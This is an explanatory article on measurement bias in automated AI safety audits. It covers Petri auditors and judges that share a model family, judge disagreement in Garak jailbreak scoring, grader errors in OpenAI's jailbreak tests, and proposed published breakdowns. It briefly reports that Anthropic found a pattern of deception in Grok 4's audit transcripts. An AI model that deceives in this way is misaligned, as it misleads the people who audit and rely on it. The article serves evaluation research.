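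Petri 3.0, the version released at the handover, makes such experiments easier. Anthropic says it separates the auditor and target into components that users can adjust independently. An add-on called Dish runs the target with its real system prompt and the software that surrounds it in normal use. The auditor then has less to invent, so results might depend less on the choice of auditor.

### Separating the judge from the auditor

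A biased judge can produce the same pattern in the averages as a biased auditor. In Petri 2.0, one judge came from each of the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. If judges change their relatives' scores by *g*, then *g*/3 remains in the averages for those three families and nothing in Grok's. Suppose *f* is −0.06 and *g* is −0.03:

| Target family | Left by the auditors | Left by the judges | Total |
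|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| GPT | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Gemini | 0 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Grok | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these invented values, Grok would look worst even if all four targets were equally safe. Anthropic did find a specific pattern of deception when it read Grok 4's transcripts, but the published averages can't show how much of the gap between Grok and the other models arose because no related model served as auditor or judge.

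Researchers can isolate the judge's effect by giving the same transcripts to different judges. Measuring the auditor's effect requires new conversations, because each auditor creates its own, but the same judges should score all of them.

#### The same answers under different judges

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, kept the attacks and answers fixed and changed only the scoring method. They ran Garak, a program that sends collections of attacks to a target, on models from Mistral, Cohere and OpenAI. They compared Garak's standard scoring, which mostly looks for set words and patterns, with the verdicts of Grok-4.1. The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of answers in six categories.

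To find out which method was more accurate, they asked GPT-5.2 to check the answers in those 22 categories. Its verdicts matched a human's on 93% of a sample of 200. These are the rates at which other scoring methods agreed with GPT-5.2:

| Scoring method | Agreement with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Garak's standard scoring | 72% |
| Phi-4 | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 85% |
| Grok-4.1 | 89% |
| Majority vote of the three models | 88% |

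Replacing the standard scoring with any of the models made a larger difference overall than switching between models, though individual categories could be quite different. For attacks made with the TAP method, Phi-4 agreed with GPT-5.2 on 94% of answers and Grok-4.1 on only 75%. The majority vote did slightly worse overall than Grok-4.1 alone, so a panel of judges isn't always more accurate than its best member.

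Erez and colleagues report that success rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction, depending on the evaluator. That figure is a limit, not a shift they observed. For each category, they took the share of answers on which Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagreed and used it as the margin of error. But disagreements in opposite directions cancel. If one judge alone counts *b* answers as failures and the other alone counts *c*, out of *n* answers, then:

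disagreement = (*b* + *c*) / *n*

change in success rate = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

Suppose two judges score the same 100 answers, and 20 are marked successful only by one judge (*b*) and 13 only by the other (*c*). The judges disagree on 33% of the answers, but switching judges changes the success rate by only 7 points. It would change by 33 points only if every disagreement went the same way.

#### When a judge's errors affect comparisons

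Differences between judges largely cancelled out when Gautam and colleagues compared targets, but the 2025 exchange is a counterexample. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the Claude models scored somewhat worse than o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI attributed most of the apparent gap to errors by the automatic grader, which tended to fail answers that redirected a harmful request instead of refusing it bluntly. The grader made such mistakes with every model, but more often with Claude. The choice of auditor can't explain this gap, because every model faced the same set of attacks.

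### What laboratories should publish

A laboratory could let readers check for bias by publishing a few breakdowns beside its averages:

| Breakdown | What readers could check |
|---|---|
| Average score and standard error for each auditor and target, with the same judges throughout | Whether auditors find more or less in their own family |
| Average score for each judge and target on the same transcripts | Whether judges favour their own family |
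| Scores for every combination of auditor, judge and target | Whether a judge treats transcripts differently when it shares a family with the auditor |
| Refusals and invalid audits for each auditor and target | Whether a low score reflects missing tests |
| Number of failures that only one auditor found | Whether each auditor adds coverage |
| Exact model versions, safeguards and reasoning settings | Whether targets or auditors differed in other ways |

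The breakdown by auditor and target should come first. Anyone with the transcripts can rerun the judges later, but new audits are more expensive, and an outsider can't recover each auditor's results from an average.

A single data file could provide most of this. Each row would list a scenario number, the auditor, target and judge, and the scores. For ten targets in the Petri 2.0 arrangement, the file would have 10,860 rows. The file wouldn't need scenario text or transcripts, so a laboratory could publish it without exposing its test to future models. Scenario numbers would let researchers compare auditors scenario by scenario, which gives more precise estimates than comparing averages.

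Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports results from a second judge, GPT-5, which regraded 250 prompts to check the Claude graders. The largest disagreement was over Llama 4. Anthropic examined the answers and found that the graders were measuring even-handedness differently. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a response that sounded helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request. Judges can therefore disagree because of different standards as well as favouritism, and a laboratory should read a sample of the disputed cases before deciding which is the cause.

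A laboratory that compares only its own models in an audit could add an outside auditor on a random sample of scenarios. Suppose its usual auditor and the outside one each run 400 scenarios against each of two models, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 on a ten-point scale. The difference between the two auditors' estimates of the gap between the models would have a standard error of 0.15 points. The laboratory could detect a difference of about 0.3 points with 1,600 sessions, fewer than half of the 4,100 that Anthropic ran for each target in September.
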